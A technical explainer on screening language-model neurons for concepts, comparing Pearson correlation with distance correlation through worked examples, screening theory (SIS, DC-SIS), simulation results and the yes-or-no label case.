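# Screening neurons for a concept with distance correlation or Pearson correlation

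## What it means to screen neurons for a concept, and the two coefficients

Screening neurons for a concept is an early step in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. The neurons in a large language model produce hundreds of thousands of numbers for every input passage. Some of these numbers track a property that a person would recognise, such as whether the passage is in French or how large a number it mentions. Researchers can't study every neuron closely, so they score each one against the property and keep a shortlist. The usual score is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line. *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) proposed distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are statistically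 independent. Pearson correlation is familiar and quick to compute, but it gives a score of zero to some neurons that follow a concept exactly. Distance correlation gives those neurons a positive score, though its values need careful interpretation.

### The task

Screening starts with a table that has one row per input and one column per unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any scalar function of the network's input. Here, "unit" on its own means the most common case, a neuron in a feed-forward layer, which is the part of a language model that transforms each token (a word or word fragment) separately. The definition also covers the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of mostly zero values. Each value on that list is a latent.

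Each cell of the table holds one unit's activation on one input. A separate column holds the concept label, which is the value the researcher assigns to each input for the concept under study. The label can be yes or no, a category such as a weekday, or a number. A screen scores each unit separately against the concept label and keeps the highest scorers for closer study.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia family of models, the largest of which has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 524,288 in all. Their data for telling nine European languages apart had 28,084 passages, so a full table of passages by neurons for that one concept group would have about 14.7 billion cells. Each passage has many tokens, and a neuron has a separate activation on each, so researchers must choose how to get a single value for each cell. Gurnee and colleagues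 averaged the activations over the passage for languages, and used the activation on the last token for compound words such as "social security".

Closer study usually means probing or ablation. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the label from a few activations. Ablation holds a unit's activation at zero to show what the model then does worse. Both are practical for dozens of units but very slow for half a million. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), an early example, did not use a separate screen. It trained one classifier on all the neurons together, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, and ablated from the top and the bottom of the ranking to test whether higher-ranked neurons mattered more. Its translation models had 500-dimensional states, so training on all the neurons at once was still practical.

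A network could spread a concept over any mixture of neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues give a partial reason for screening single ones. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the individual neurons from other axes through the same space. In early layers of one Pythia model, they found that the 50 best neurons predicted compound words better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons.

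Statisticians had met the same problem of finding a few relevant variables among many in genetics, with thousands of genes and a few dozen patients. In *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2008) named the obvious remedy sure independence screening (SIS) and gave it a theory. SIS ranks the variables by absolute Pearson correlation with the outcome and keeps the top d. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows times the number of columns. For n rows, they suggest a d of n − 1 or n/log n; with 10,000 inputs, the second rule would keep 1,086 of Pythia's 524,288 neurons. "Sure" refers to the sure screening property, which guarantees that the probability of the shortlist containing every relevant variable tends to one as the sample grows. Fan and Lv proved this property for linear models under certain conditions. They also warned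 that with many variables, some chance correlations will be high. For half a million independent, normally distributed units and 1,000 inputs, the largest absolute correlation with an unrelated label is around 0.15.

In a regression, the variables predict the outcome, and a variable is relevant if its regression coefficient is nonzero. In a language model, the label and the neuron's activation both depend on the input, since the label describes the input and the neuron responds to it. A neuron therefore counts as "relevant" if its activation depends on the label. Distance correlation and Pearson correlation are both symmetric, so swapping the label and the activation doesn't change the ranking.

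### Pearson correlation

The Pearson correlation r is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the unit's activation on input i, yᵢ is the label, and a bar marks a mean. An input adds to the numerator when its activation and label are both above or both below their means, and subtracts when one is above and the other below. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie on a sloping straight line. It is zero when the additions and subtractions cancel, which can happen whether the two variables are unrelated or closely related. Newton (2009) notes in *Introducing the Discussion Paper by Székely and Rizzo* that statisticians have always had to add the caveat that zero correlation implies independence only for jointly normal data.

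People nonetheless use Pearson correlation or something close to it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) locates each concept in the feature dimension that has the highest correlation with it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) correlates recurring patterns of activity in an image model with image classes and counts a pattern towards a class when r exceeds 0.2. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) instead uses average precision, which is high when the inputs with the concept have the highest activations. Average precision doesn't depend on a linear relationship, but using it still assumes that more activation means more of the concept.

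There is good evidence for using Pearson correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 17 scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked the right concept above the wrong ones. Pearson correlation came first, with an average of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Spearman correlation, which replaces values with ranks, scored only 0.09, because most inputs neither contain a given concept nor activate its unit, and the meaningless ranks of these inputs outweigh the rest. But training increases an output neuron's activation when its class is present, so a test on such neurons is unlikely to count against a score that measures increasing responses. The test doesn't show how well Pearson correlation works for units deeper in a network that respond in some other shape.

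### Distance correlation

Distance correlation, dCor for short, replaces each variable by the distances between its values. For n inputs the calculation has four steps.

1. Write down the distance between every pair of activations, aₖₗ = |xₖ − xₗ|, and between every pair of labels, bₖₗ = |yₖ − yₗ|. This gives two n × n matrices.
2. Centre each matrix twice: from every entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole matrix. Call the results A and B. All their rows and columns now average zero.
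3. Multiply A and B cell by cell and average the n² products. This is the squared distance covariance, dCov².
4. Do the same with A and itself, and with B and itself, to get two squared distance variances. Divide dCov² by the square root of their product. The result is the squared distance correlation, and its square root is dCor.

Ordinary covariance is large when inputs above average on one variable are also above average on the other. Distance covariance is large when pairs of inputs that lie unusually far apart on one variable also lie unusually far apart on the other. The labels don't have to be numbers. Newton applied the method to genetic data on mice, setting the distance between two genotypes to 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. We can define distances between weekdays or languages the same way.

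Székely and colleagues use characteristic functions to prove that averaging products of distances can detect every kind of dependence. The characteristic function of a variable X gives the average of cos(tX) + i·sin(tX) at each frequency t, and it determines the distribution of X. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones at every pair of frequencies t and s. Székely and colleagues define dCov² as the total squared difference between the joint function and that product, with weight 1/(π²t²s²) at each pair of frequencies. Because the weight is positive everywhere, dCov² is zero only if the two are equal everywhere, which means the variables are independent.

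The integral of (1 − cos tx)/t² over all frequencies t is π|x|, so the 1/t² weight turns the comparison of waves into a comparison of distances (absolute differences). The sample version of the gap then exactly equals the average of centred products. If the weight had a finite integral, the coefficient would approach r² as the variables shrink in scale, and could come arbitrarily close to zero for dependent variables with r = 0.

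The theorem requires only that both variables have finite first moments, meaning that their average absolute values are finite. Some heavy-tailed distributions fail this condition, but activations meet it in practice because a model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs. The more important restriction is that the theorem concerns the true distribution. In a finite sample, the plain dCor of unrelated variables is almost always above zero.

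### Five points worked by hand

Suppose a unit's activation takes the values x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 on five inputs, and the label is y = x², so the labels are 4, 1, 0, 1, 4. The activation completely determines the label. The mean of x is 0 and the mean of y is 2, so the products of the deviations in the numerator of Pearson's r are −4, 1, 0, −1 and 4. They sum to zero, so r = 0.

For distance correlation, the five x-values have row means of 2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 2, and the whole distance matrix averages 1.6. The y-values have row means of 2, 1.4, 2, 1.4 and 2, with an overall mean of 1.76. The top left entry of A is therefore 0 − 2 − 2 + 1.6 = −2.4. The full matrix A, with rows and columns labelled by x, is:

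| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The matrix B, for the same five inputs in the same order, is:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |
| −1 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
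| 0 | 1.76 | −0.64 | −2.24 | −0.64 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
| 2 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |

The 25 products sum to 11.2, so dCov² = 11.2/25 = 0.448. The squared distance variances are 1.216 for x and 2.330 for y. Dividing 0.448 by the square root of their product gives a squared dCor of about 0.266, so dCor is about 0.52.

So a label that the activation determines exactly scores only 0.52. Székely and colleagues prove that the sample dCor reaches 1 only when one variable is an exact linear function of the other (for vectors, up to a rotation). dCor therefore detects any kind of relation but is still biased toward linear ones. For jointly normal variables, dCor is a fixed, increasing function of |r| and never exceeds it. An r of 0.5 corresponds to a dCor of 0.45, and an r of about 0.56 is enough to match the parabola's 0.52. A ranking by dCor can therefore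 place a fairly noisy linear unit above a perfect U-shaped one. A cut-off chosen for r also corresponds to a different strength of relation when applied to dCor.

### The upward bias, and the statistic C

If the five points make up the whole distribution, each with probability one fifth, then 0.52 is the true distance correlation. If they are a sample from something larger, 0.52 is an inflated estimate, and with only five points the inflation is large. Shuffling the labels at random among the inputs destroys any real relation, yet the squared distance covariance averages (1.6 × 1.76)/4 = 0.704 over all possible shuffles, which is more than the 0.448 of the true pairing.

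The excess comes from the diagonal. Every input is at distance zero from itself, so double centring leaves the diagonal entries of both matrices at or below zero, and their products add to the total however the labels are assigned. In the example, the five diagonal cells contribute 15.04 and the other twenty contribute −3.84, for a sum of 11.2. In general, the average over shuffles is the product of the two overall mean distances divided by n − 1, so the bias shrinks as the sample grows but does not disappear at the sample sizes people use.

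A corrected estimate, set out in *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (Shen, Panda and Vogelstein, 2019), removes this bias. It puts zeros on the diagonal, divides row and column sums by n − 2 instead of n, divides the grand sum by (n − 1)(n − 2), and divides the sum of the products by n(n − 3). Normalising as before gives the bias-corrected statistic C, which lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero when the variables are independent. For the five points, the corrected covariance is −0.8 and the corrected variances are 1.067 and 3.6, so C is about −0.41. Five points are too few to distinguish this parabola from shuffled data. With twenty copies of each point, or 100 inputs, the plain squared dCor stays at 0.266 while C rises to 0.253, and the average squared dCor of shuffled data drops to 0.017.

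C estimates the squared distance correlation, and its root is not taken because C can be negative. A C of 0.25 corresponds to a dCor of 0.5, and a C of 0.04, which looks negligible, to a dCor of 0.2. C is therefore comparable to r², not r. The term "distance correlation" is easy to misread in the literature, because Shen and colleagues use it for statistics without the root, whereas Székely and colleagues take the root. Squaring doesn't change the order of the plain scores, but it changes the meaning of every cut-off. Getting a p-value from C is a separate step, which can use repeated shuffling or a faster approximation.

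### Straight directions and bent units

The linear representation hypothesis gives interpretability researchers a theoretical reason to expect linear scores to work. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) states the hypothesis in two parts. The first is that every representation in a pretrained language model lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that the model's internal state is a sparse sum of such representations. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) explain the hypothesis's appeal. A network mostly adds and multiplies matrices, so a later layer can read a concept off a direction with a single projection, while a curved encoding would need extra parameters to decode. They called the direct evidence for the hypothesis slim at the time.

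Even if the hypothesis holds, it concerns directions, which are weighted sums of many units, while a screen scores one unit at a time. The covariance of a weighted sum with the label is the weighted sum of the units' covariances with the label. So if some direction in a layer correlates with the label, at least one unit must too, and a Pearson screen with unlimited data would find such a unit. But it can miss other units that a linear readout needs. Suppose the concept label is x, with the same five values as before, and one unit outputs x + x² while another outputs x². The first unit has an r of 0.65 with the label and the second has an r of 0, so SIS would discard the second. Yet a linear readout of x needs both units, because x is their difference.

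Pearson correlation can be high even when a neuron's response is nonlinear. The function that feed-forward layers apply to each neuron typically flattens negative values and passes positive ones through. A neuron that outputs zero for the negative half of a normally distributed quantity and copies the positive half still has an r of 0.86 with that quantity. But r drops sharply when the response rises and then falls, or when a concept sits in the middle of a neuron's range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that single neurons in several language models carry more than one concept, each in its own roughly bell-shaped band of activation. If other concepts occupy the bands on both sides, the mean activation with the concept can equal the mean without it, which makes r zero.

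Conversely, a concept can follow a curve through a layer while some unit tracks it in a straight line. Engels and colleagues dispute the first part of the hypothesis because they found weekdays and months arranged in circles in several models. They still regard a circle as linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but no single line contains it. They also cite earlier work that found numbers from 0 to 100 arranged in a U. Along a U, one coordinate rises steadily with the number while the other falls and then rises. A unit aligned with the first coordinate would score very high in a Pearson screen, while a unit aligned with the second would score near zero. The shape of the representation in the layer therefore does not determine which coefficient will find a particular unit.

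The choice of label can matter as much as the choice of coefficient. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The first team to study it labeled pieces as black or white and could recover the state of the board only with nonlinear probes. Later researchers found that the network linearly represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

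### Distance correlation on neurons

Li, Zhong and Zhu (2012), in *Feature Screening via Distance Correlation Learning*, adapted SIS to use distance correlation and called the result DC-SIS. It scores each variable by its squared sample distance correlation with the outcome and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For normal data it produces the same ranking as SIS, and its sure screening theorem does not require a linear relation. The procedure could be applied unchanged to a table of activations.

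Even so, five searches of arXiv and one of the wider web in December 2026 found no published study that ran DC-SIS on a language model's neurons, though they may have missed one. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026) applies distance correlation to language models that process sound, but it compares whole layers, not single neurons, with recordings of human brain activity. *Deep Feature Screening* (2022) uses a rank-based version to select a dataset's input variables by how well they match a neural network's encoding. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) do score single neurons and sparse autoencoder latents in a way that can register nonlinear responses, but they use the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much a unit's activation distribution differs between concepts.

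The most closely related work, *INTENSE* (2026), screens an animal's brain cells against its behaviour using mutual information, which, like distance correlation, is zero only under independence. On synthetic recordings with continuous behavioural variables, it detected more than twice as many true neuron–behaviour pairs as a correlation screen, and 99% of its detections were real. The simulated cells responded only within a limited range of their variable, as cells that encode location do, so Pearson correlation was poorly suited to most of the relations. For variables with only two states, dependence amounts to a difference in activity between the states, and simply comparing that activity worked as well as mutual information.

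## Simulated data with a known answer

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equation that produces the response and so knows which variables belong on the shortlist. Nobody knows this for the neurons of a language model. In the paper that introduced DC-SIS, Li and colleagues proved that it has the sure screening property and tested it on simulated data. Their simulated variables correspond to neurons, and the response, Y, to the concept label.

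### The guarantee for DC-SIS

Let ω be the true squared distance correlation between a variable and the response, and let ω̂ be its estimate from n rows of data. The theorem covers a version of DC-SIS that keeps every variable with ω̂ ≥ c·n^(−κ), where c and κ are constants. It has two conditions:

- **Tails.** For some t > 0, the averages of exp(tX²) and exp(tY²) must be finite, with a single bound for all the variables X. In other words, extreme values must be about as rare as they are in a normal distribution. Variables with a fixed range also qualify.
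- **Minimum signal.** Every relevant variable must have ω ≥ 2c·n^(−κ), with 0 ≤ κ < 1/2. The weakest relevant variable may have a smaller ω in larger samples, but ω must shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

The relevant variables therefore have true scores of at least twice the cut-off. If every estimate lies within c·n^(−κ) of its true value, none of them can fall below it. Most of the proof consists of bounding the chance of a larger error. For s relevant variables and any γ between 0 and 1/2 − κ, the result is:

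P(shortlist contains every relevant variable) ≥ 1 − O(s·[exp(−c₁·n^(1−2(κ+γ))) + n·exp(−c₂·n^γ)])

The proof caps the products of distances at a level that grows like n^γ. The term with c₁ bounds the error in averaging the capped products, and the term with c₂ bounds the chance that some row exceeds the cap. Both terms go to zero as n grows.

The total number of variables, p, does not appear in this bound. It matters for the irrelevant variables, whose estimates must also stay close to their true values to keep the shortlist short. Li and colleagues show that all p estimates stay close simultaneously if log p grows more slowly than n^((1−2κ)/3), or more slowly than n^(1−2κ) when every variable has a fixed range. At the slower rate with κ = 0, having eight times as many rows roughly doubles the largest log p allowed, which squares the number of variables allowed. Activations have a fixed range,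 so the faster rate applies. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no sample size or shortlist length for half a million neurons.

Fan and Lv proved their guarantee for SIS under a linear model, in which Y is a weighted sum of the variables plus normally distributed noise. After a linear transformation removes the correlations among the variables, their joint distribution must be spherically symmetric, as a multivariate normal distribution is. Every nonzero coefficient must be at least of order n^(−κ), and every relevant variable must have a covariance with Y in proportion to its coefficient. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix must grow no faster than n^τ, which excludes strong collinearity. If 2κ + τ < 1, a shortlist shorter than n contains every relevant variable with probability 1 − O(exp(−C·n^(1−2κ)/log n)).

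DC-SIS does not require the linear model or the conditions on symmetry and collinearity. *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality* (Fan and Song, 2009) extends the SIS guarantee to a wider family of models that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, but the researcher must still choose a model in advance.

The guarantees for SIS and DC-SIS both assume that each relevant variable has a strong enough relation with the response on its own. Fan and Lv constructed a linear example that breaks this condition: Y = 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ − 15√0.5·X₄ + ε, where ε is noise and X₄ has a correlation of √0.5 with every other variable. X₄ has the largest coefficient, about −10.6, but its direct effect exactly cancels the effect of its correlation with the other three, leaving it uncorrelated with Y. With 1,000 variables and 20, 50 or 70 rows, SIS did not find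 all four in any of 200 data sets. Distance correlation would not help, because X₄ and Y are jointly normal, so being uncorrelated makes them independent.

### Four models

Li and colleagues generated 200 rows of 2,000 or 5,000 standard normal variables. The correlation between Xᵢ and Xⱼ was 0.5^|i−j| in one setting and 0.8^|i−j| in the other, so neighbouring variables were correlated and distant ones nearly independent. Four variables determined the response, along with standard normal noise ε:

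- 1.a: Y = 2β₁X₁ + 0.5β₂X₂ + 3β₃·1(X₁₂ < 0) + 2β₄X₂₂ + ε
- 1.b: Y = 2β₁X₁X₂ + 3β₂·1(X₁₂ < 0) + 2β₃X₂₂ + ε
- 1.c: Y = 2β₁X₁X₂ + 3β₂·1(X₁₂ < 0)·X₂₂ + ε
- 1.d: Y = 2β₁X₁ + 0.5β₂X₂ + 3β₃·1(X₁₂ < 0) + exp(2|X₂₂|)·ε

The term 1(X₁₂ < 0) equals 1 when X₁₂ is negative and 0 otherwise. Each β has a random sign and a random size, typically around 2.3. Li and colleagues ran each experiment 500 times and recorded how long a shortlist had to be to include all four active variables, which is 4 if the ranking is perfect.

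In *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*, Huo and Székely (2014) repeated these simulations with 20,000 rows, which their faster algorithm made practical. The table gives the median shortlist length needed with 5,000 variables and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours.

| Model | SIS, 200 rows | DC-SIS, 200 rows | SIS, 20,000 rows | DC-SIS, 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.a | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
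| 1.b | 2,729 | 45 | 2,751 | 8 |
| 1.c | 3,604.5 | 53 | 3,790 | 6 |
| 1.d | 2,808.5 | 15 | 1,346 | 5 |

For comparison, if two of the 5,000 variables were ranked at random, the lower-ranked one would have a median position of about 3,536. SIS is not far from that in models 1.b and 1.c, even with a hundred times more data.

In model 1.a the two methods perform about equally well. Its only nonlinear term is a step, which Pearson correlation can still detect because a standard normal variable has an r of −0.80 with the indicator that it is negative. The medians rise slightly in the rerun with the larger sample because the signals were weaker. The formula for the coefficients includes the term 4·log n/√n, which falls from 1.5 to 0.28.

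### The trace of a product

Model 1.b contains X₁ and X₂ only as a product. Their covariances with that product are the averages of X₁²X₂ and X₁X₂², which are zero by symmetry. SIS therefore has no signal to detect in either variable, however many rows there are.

Each factor still leaves a trace in the response. If the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is ρ, we can write X₂ as ρX₁ + √(1−ρ²)·W, where W is standard normal and independent of X₁. When X₁ has the value x, the product is then

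ρx² + √(1−ρ²)·x·W

The average of the product follows a parabola in x, and its spread grows in proportion to |x|. A plot of Y against X₁ would show a shallow U that is narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. Distance correlation responds to both changes. If ρ were zero, the U would disappear but the change in spread would remain, so X₁ and Y would still be dependent.

This also explains why DC-SIS finds the product more easily when neighbours are more strongly correlated. With every β at 2.3, the parabola accounts for about 17% of the variance of Y when ρ = 0.5 and about 39% when ρ = 0.8, and the median shortlist for model 1.b falls from 45 to 11. In model 1.a, stronger correlation instead lengthens the median shortlist, from 4 to 14 for DC-SIS and from 5 to 26.5 for SIS, because irrelevant neighbours of the active variables also score highly.

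Li and colleagues also tested a third method, sure independent ranking and screening (SIRS), which uses only the order of the responses. It can handle a response distorted by an increasing function, but it detects a variable only if the variable's average changes with the response. Reversing the signs of both X₁ and X₂ leaves their product unchanged, so the average of X₁ is zero at every level of Y. SIRS needed a median shortlist of 3,249 in model 1.b, which is worse than SIS. A screen that is nonlinear only in the response can therefore miss variables that act through a product.

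In model 1.c, X₂₂ contributes to Y only when X₁₂ is negative. The average of Y is almost the same whether or not X₁₂ is negative, but Y varies more when it is. SIS almost never finds X₁₂, but it does find X₂₂, because Y rises or falls with X₂₂ in half of the rows.

Model 1.d has ordinary linear terms, but its noise is multiplied by exp(2|X₂₂|), which is below 3.9 in half of the rows and above 170 in about one row in a hundred. Those few rows dominate the covariances that SIS uses. Distance correlation is affected much less, because a row with an enormous response lies at roughly the same large distance from all the other rows, and double centring subtracts that common distance.

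The theorem does not cover three of the four models. The product of two normal variables has heavier tails than the tail condition allows, which excludes 1.b and 1.c, and the exponential factor excludes 1.d. Li and colleagues say that their conditions may not be the weakest possible, and the simulations suggest that DC-SIS works more widely than the proof covers. But the simulations are the only evidence that it works on the models where it clearly beats SIS.

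### What DC-SIS missed

A median of 45 means that half of the runs needed a longer shortlist. With 200 rows, the n/log n rule gives a length of 37. At that length, again with 5,000 variables and a correlation of 0.5, DC-SIS kept all four active variables in 95% of runs for model 1.a, 46% for 1.b, 41% for 1.c and 65% for 1.d. SIS did so in 94%, 2%, 0% and 1%. DC-SIS missed each factor of the product in model 1.b in about 40% of runs, and it missed the switch, X₁₂, in model 1.c in 39%. Tripling the shortlist to 111 raised its success rates in 1.b, 1.c and 1.d only to 68%, 64% and 79%. In 5% of runs for model 1.b, DC-SIS needed a shortlist of more than 950.

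More data fixes most of these failures. With 20,000 rows and a shortlist of 50, Huo and Székely found all four variables in 100% of runs for model 1.b, 99% for 1.c and 92% for 1.d. However, 5% of the runs for 1.d still needed a shortlist of more than 1,000 variables. The missing variable was usually X₂, which has the smallest coefficient and so is the hardest to distinguish from noise.

Unlike a single Pearson correlation, distance correlation can also screen against a response with several components. Li and colleagues generated pairs of responses that were each standard normal regardless of the variables' values. Two of the variables affected only the correlation between the two responses, so screening against either response separately could not have found them. When DC-SIS screened against the pair together, it had to keep a median of 48 of the 5,000 variables to include both.

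### A filtering test with a poor result

Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025) were much less favourable in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, concluding that distance correlation "performed poorly for univariate filtering purposes". They generated several hundred variables from a mixture of distributions, standardised them, and used ten of them to produce the response Y = exp(5 + X₁ + … + X₁₀) + η, where η is standard normal noise. They then tested each variable separately for dependence on Y. They calculated p-values for distance correlation both by shuffling the data (the permutation version) and with a chi-square approximation (the asymptotic version). The table gives the average number of variables that each test selected.

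| Test | True, n = 100 | False, n = 100 | True, n = 1,000 | False, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, permutation | 3.7 | 19.9 | 4.3 | 45.7 |
| Distance correlation, asymptotic | 3.6 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 12.1 |
| Pearson correlation | 2.7 | 18.0 | 2.6 | 17.0 |

At all five sample sizes in the study, both versions of distance correlation found more of the true variables than Pearson correlation did, and the asymptotic version also made fewer false selections.

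Most of the false positives come from testing each variable at the 5% significance level. The paper mentions no correction for the number of tests, so any valid test should select about 5% of the irrelevant variables. Since 390 of the 400 variables are irrelevant, that is about 19.5 false positives. A screen can instead rank the variables and keep the top d, but the study does not report where the ten true variables ranked.

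The count of 45.7 is harder to explain. The paper describes the design inconsistently, mentioning eight distributions but naming seven, and giving a total of 400 variables but listing 800 coefficients. Even 790 irrelevant variables would produce only 39.5 false positives on average. The permutation version's count also stays near 20 up to n = 300 but jumps to 29.6 at n = 500, whereas a permutation test should have the same error rate at every sample size. In the same paper's trials on independent pairs of variables, the permutation test wrongly rejected independence in 4.0% to 6.1% of cases at n = 1,000. The excess therefore probably comes from an undescribed feature of the simulation or an error in it, and is weak evidence about distance correlation.

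The low number of true variables is a more serious concern, and the exponential response is a likely cause. If the ten active variables were normal, each would have a correlation of 0.32 with their sum but only about 0.007 with the exponential of that sum. About one row in a hundred would have a response more than 1,500 times the median, so a few rows would largely determine the result. This response also violates the tail condition for DC-SIS. It is unclear how much of the loss the response explains, partly because the paper does not say which distributions the active variables came from. One of the distributions was the Cauchy, whose extreme values are so large that a single active Cauchy variable could make one row's response far larger than all the others.

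Kontemeniotis and colleagues based their test on an example from *Model-free controlled variable selection via data splitting* (Han, Guo and Zou, 2022), where methods that ignored the size of the response worked well on the same kind of response. Han and colleagues used 1,000 variables, ten of them active, with n = 500. Their own method divides the responses into four slices and uses only which slice each one falls in. When the variables were normal, it found 98.7% of the active variables, and 18.3% of its selections were false. A method based on linear regression of the raw response found 4.3% of the active variables. Han and colleagues also tried a screen that uses slices to score each variable separately. Its top 40 contained all ten active variables in every run, so scoring variables one at a time can work well on an exponential response.

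Another remedy is to change the coefficient. Ma, Ke and Ren (2022) developed a version of distance correlation that is less sensitive to extreme values. In *Robust distance correlation for variable screening*, they reported that it selected variables better than existing screening methods on heavy-tailed data.

It is often simpler to rescale a concept label before screening. Li and colleagues point out that a strictly increasing or decreasing transformation neither creates nor removes dependence, although it can change the score a great deal. If the label ranges from one to a billion, a screen on the raw values would depend mostly on the few largest, and taking logarithms avoids this. Replacing the labels with their ranks has a similar effect. Ranking the activations seems riskier, since Spearman correlation scored low in the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues.

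## Yes-or-no concepts: when a difference in means is enough

Most concept labels have only two values. Gurnee and colleagues split even features with many categories, such as the language of a passage, into separate yes-or-no questions (French or not, German or not), which gave them more than 100 tasks. With a two-valued label, both coefficients compare the inputs that have the concept with the inputs that don't. Pearson correlation compares the unit's average activation in the two groups, while distance correlation compares the full distributions. Pearson correlation therefore fails completely only when the averages are equal but the distributions differ.

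### What each coefficient compares

Suppose a share p of the inputs has the concept, labelled 1, and a share q = 1 − p does not, labelled 0. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the unit's mean activation with and without the concept, and let σ² be its variance over all inputs. The covariance of activation and label is pq(μ₁ − μ₀), and the variance of the label is pq, so

r² = pq(μ₁ − μ₀)² / σ²

Statisticians also call r the point-biserial correlation in this setting. *smartcor* (2026) proves that the two formulas are algebraically identical for any distribution of the activations.

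For distance correlation, two labels are at distance 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let A be the average distance between an activation with the concept and one without it. Let B be the average distance between two independent activations with the concept, and C the same for two without it. For a whole distribution, squared distance covariance has three parts:

- the average product of the activation distance and the label distance for a pair of inputs, which is 2pqA;
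- plus the product of the two average distances, which is 2pq(p²B + q²C + 2pqA);
- minus twice the average product when the two distances share only one input, which is 2pq(A + pB + qC).

Most of the terms cancel, leaving

dCov² = 2p²q²(2A − B − C)

The expression in brackets is the energy distance between the two groups of activations, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The name comes from an analogy with the potential energy between objects in a gravitational field, according to *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026). Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing* that the same formula holds exactly for the plain sample estimates, with the observed shares in place of p and q.

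The squared distance variance of the label is 4p²q². Dividing by the square roots of the two squared distance variances gives

dCor² = pq(2A − B − C) / dVar

where dVar is the square root of the unit's squared distance variance. This has the same form as r², with the energy distance in place of the squared difference in means and dVar in place of the ordinary variance.

The energy distance is easier to picture with cumulative curves. Let F₁(t) be the share of activations at or below t among inputs with the concept, and F₀(t) the share among the others. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives a short proof of the connection. The distance between two activations is the length of the range of thresholds t that separate them. At each threshold, a pair with one activation from each group is separated with probability F₁(1 − F₀) + F₀(1 − F₁). For a pair from the same group,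 the probability is 2F₁(1 − F₁) or 2F₀(1 − F₀). Combining these as 2A − B − C leaves 2(F₁ − F₀)² at each threshold, so

energy distance = 2∫(F₁(t) − F₀(t))² dt

The difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, is the integral of F₀(t) − F₁(t) without the square. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, the gaps all have the same sign, so neither coefficient is zero. If the curves cross, gaps with opposite signs partly cancel in the difference in means, but their squares still add up in the energy distance. Pearson correlation is zero only when the gaps cancel exactly.

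### Rare concepts

The factor pq is 0.25 when half the inputs have the concept and 0.0099 when 1% do. If a unit's activations have bell-shaped distributions of equal width in both groups, with means two standard deviations apart, its r is 0.71 when half the inputs have the concept but only 0.20 when 1% do. Its dCor in the 1% case is about 0.17. The typical score of an unrelated unit does not fall in the same way, because it depends mainly on the number of inputs. So for a unit whose overall spread hardly depends on the concept, distinguishing its score from chance takes about 25 times as many inputs when 1% have the concept as when half do.

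Rarity shrinks the two coefficients mainly for units that also vary for reasons other than the concept. If a unit outputs 1 with the concept and 0 without it, both coefficients equal 1 however rare the concept is, because the unit's own spread shrinks along with pq.

Researchers can often choose p when they build the dataset. In the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, the share of positive examples ranged from 11% for languages to 50% for facts such as whether a person is alive. Balancing the data makes a real relation easier to detect, but the score then describes the balanced dataset, not ordinary text. Balancing can also change the ranking of units, because a unit's overall spread depends on the mix of inputs. Within a single dataset, pq is the same for every unit, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

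### Units with equal means

Suppose half the inputs have the concept. A unit's activation is 0 on inputs without the concept, and +1 or −1 equally often on inputs with it. The absolute value of the activation identifies the concept perfectly, but the mean activation is 0 in both groups, so r = 0. The average distances are A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, so the energy distance is 1. The unit's squared distance variance is 5/16, so dVar is about 0.559. The squared distance correlation is 0.25/0.559, or about 0.447, so dCor is about 0.67.

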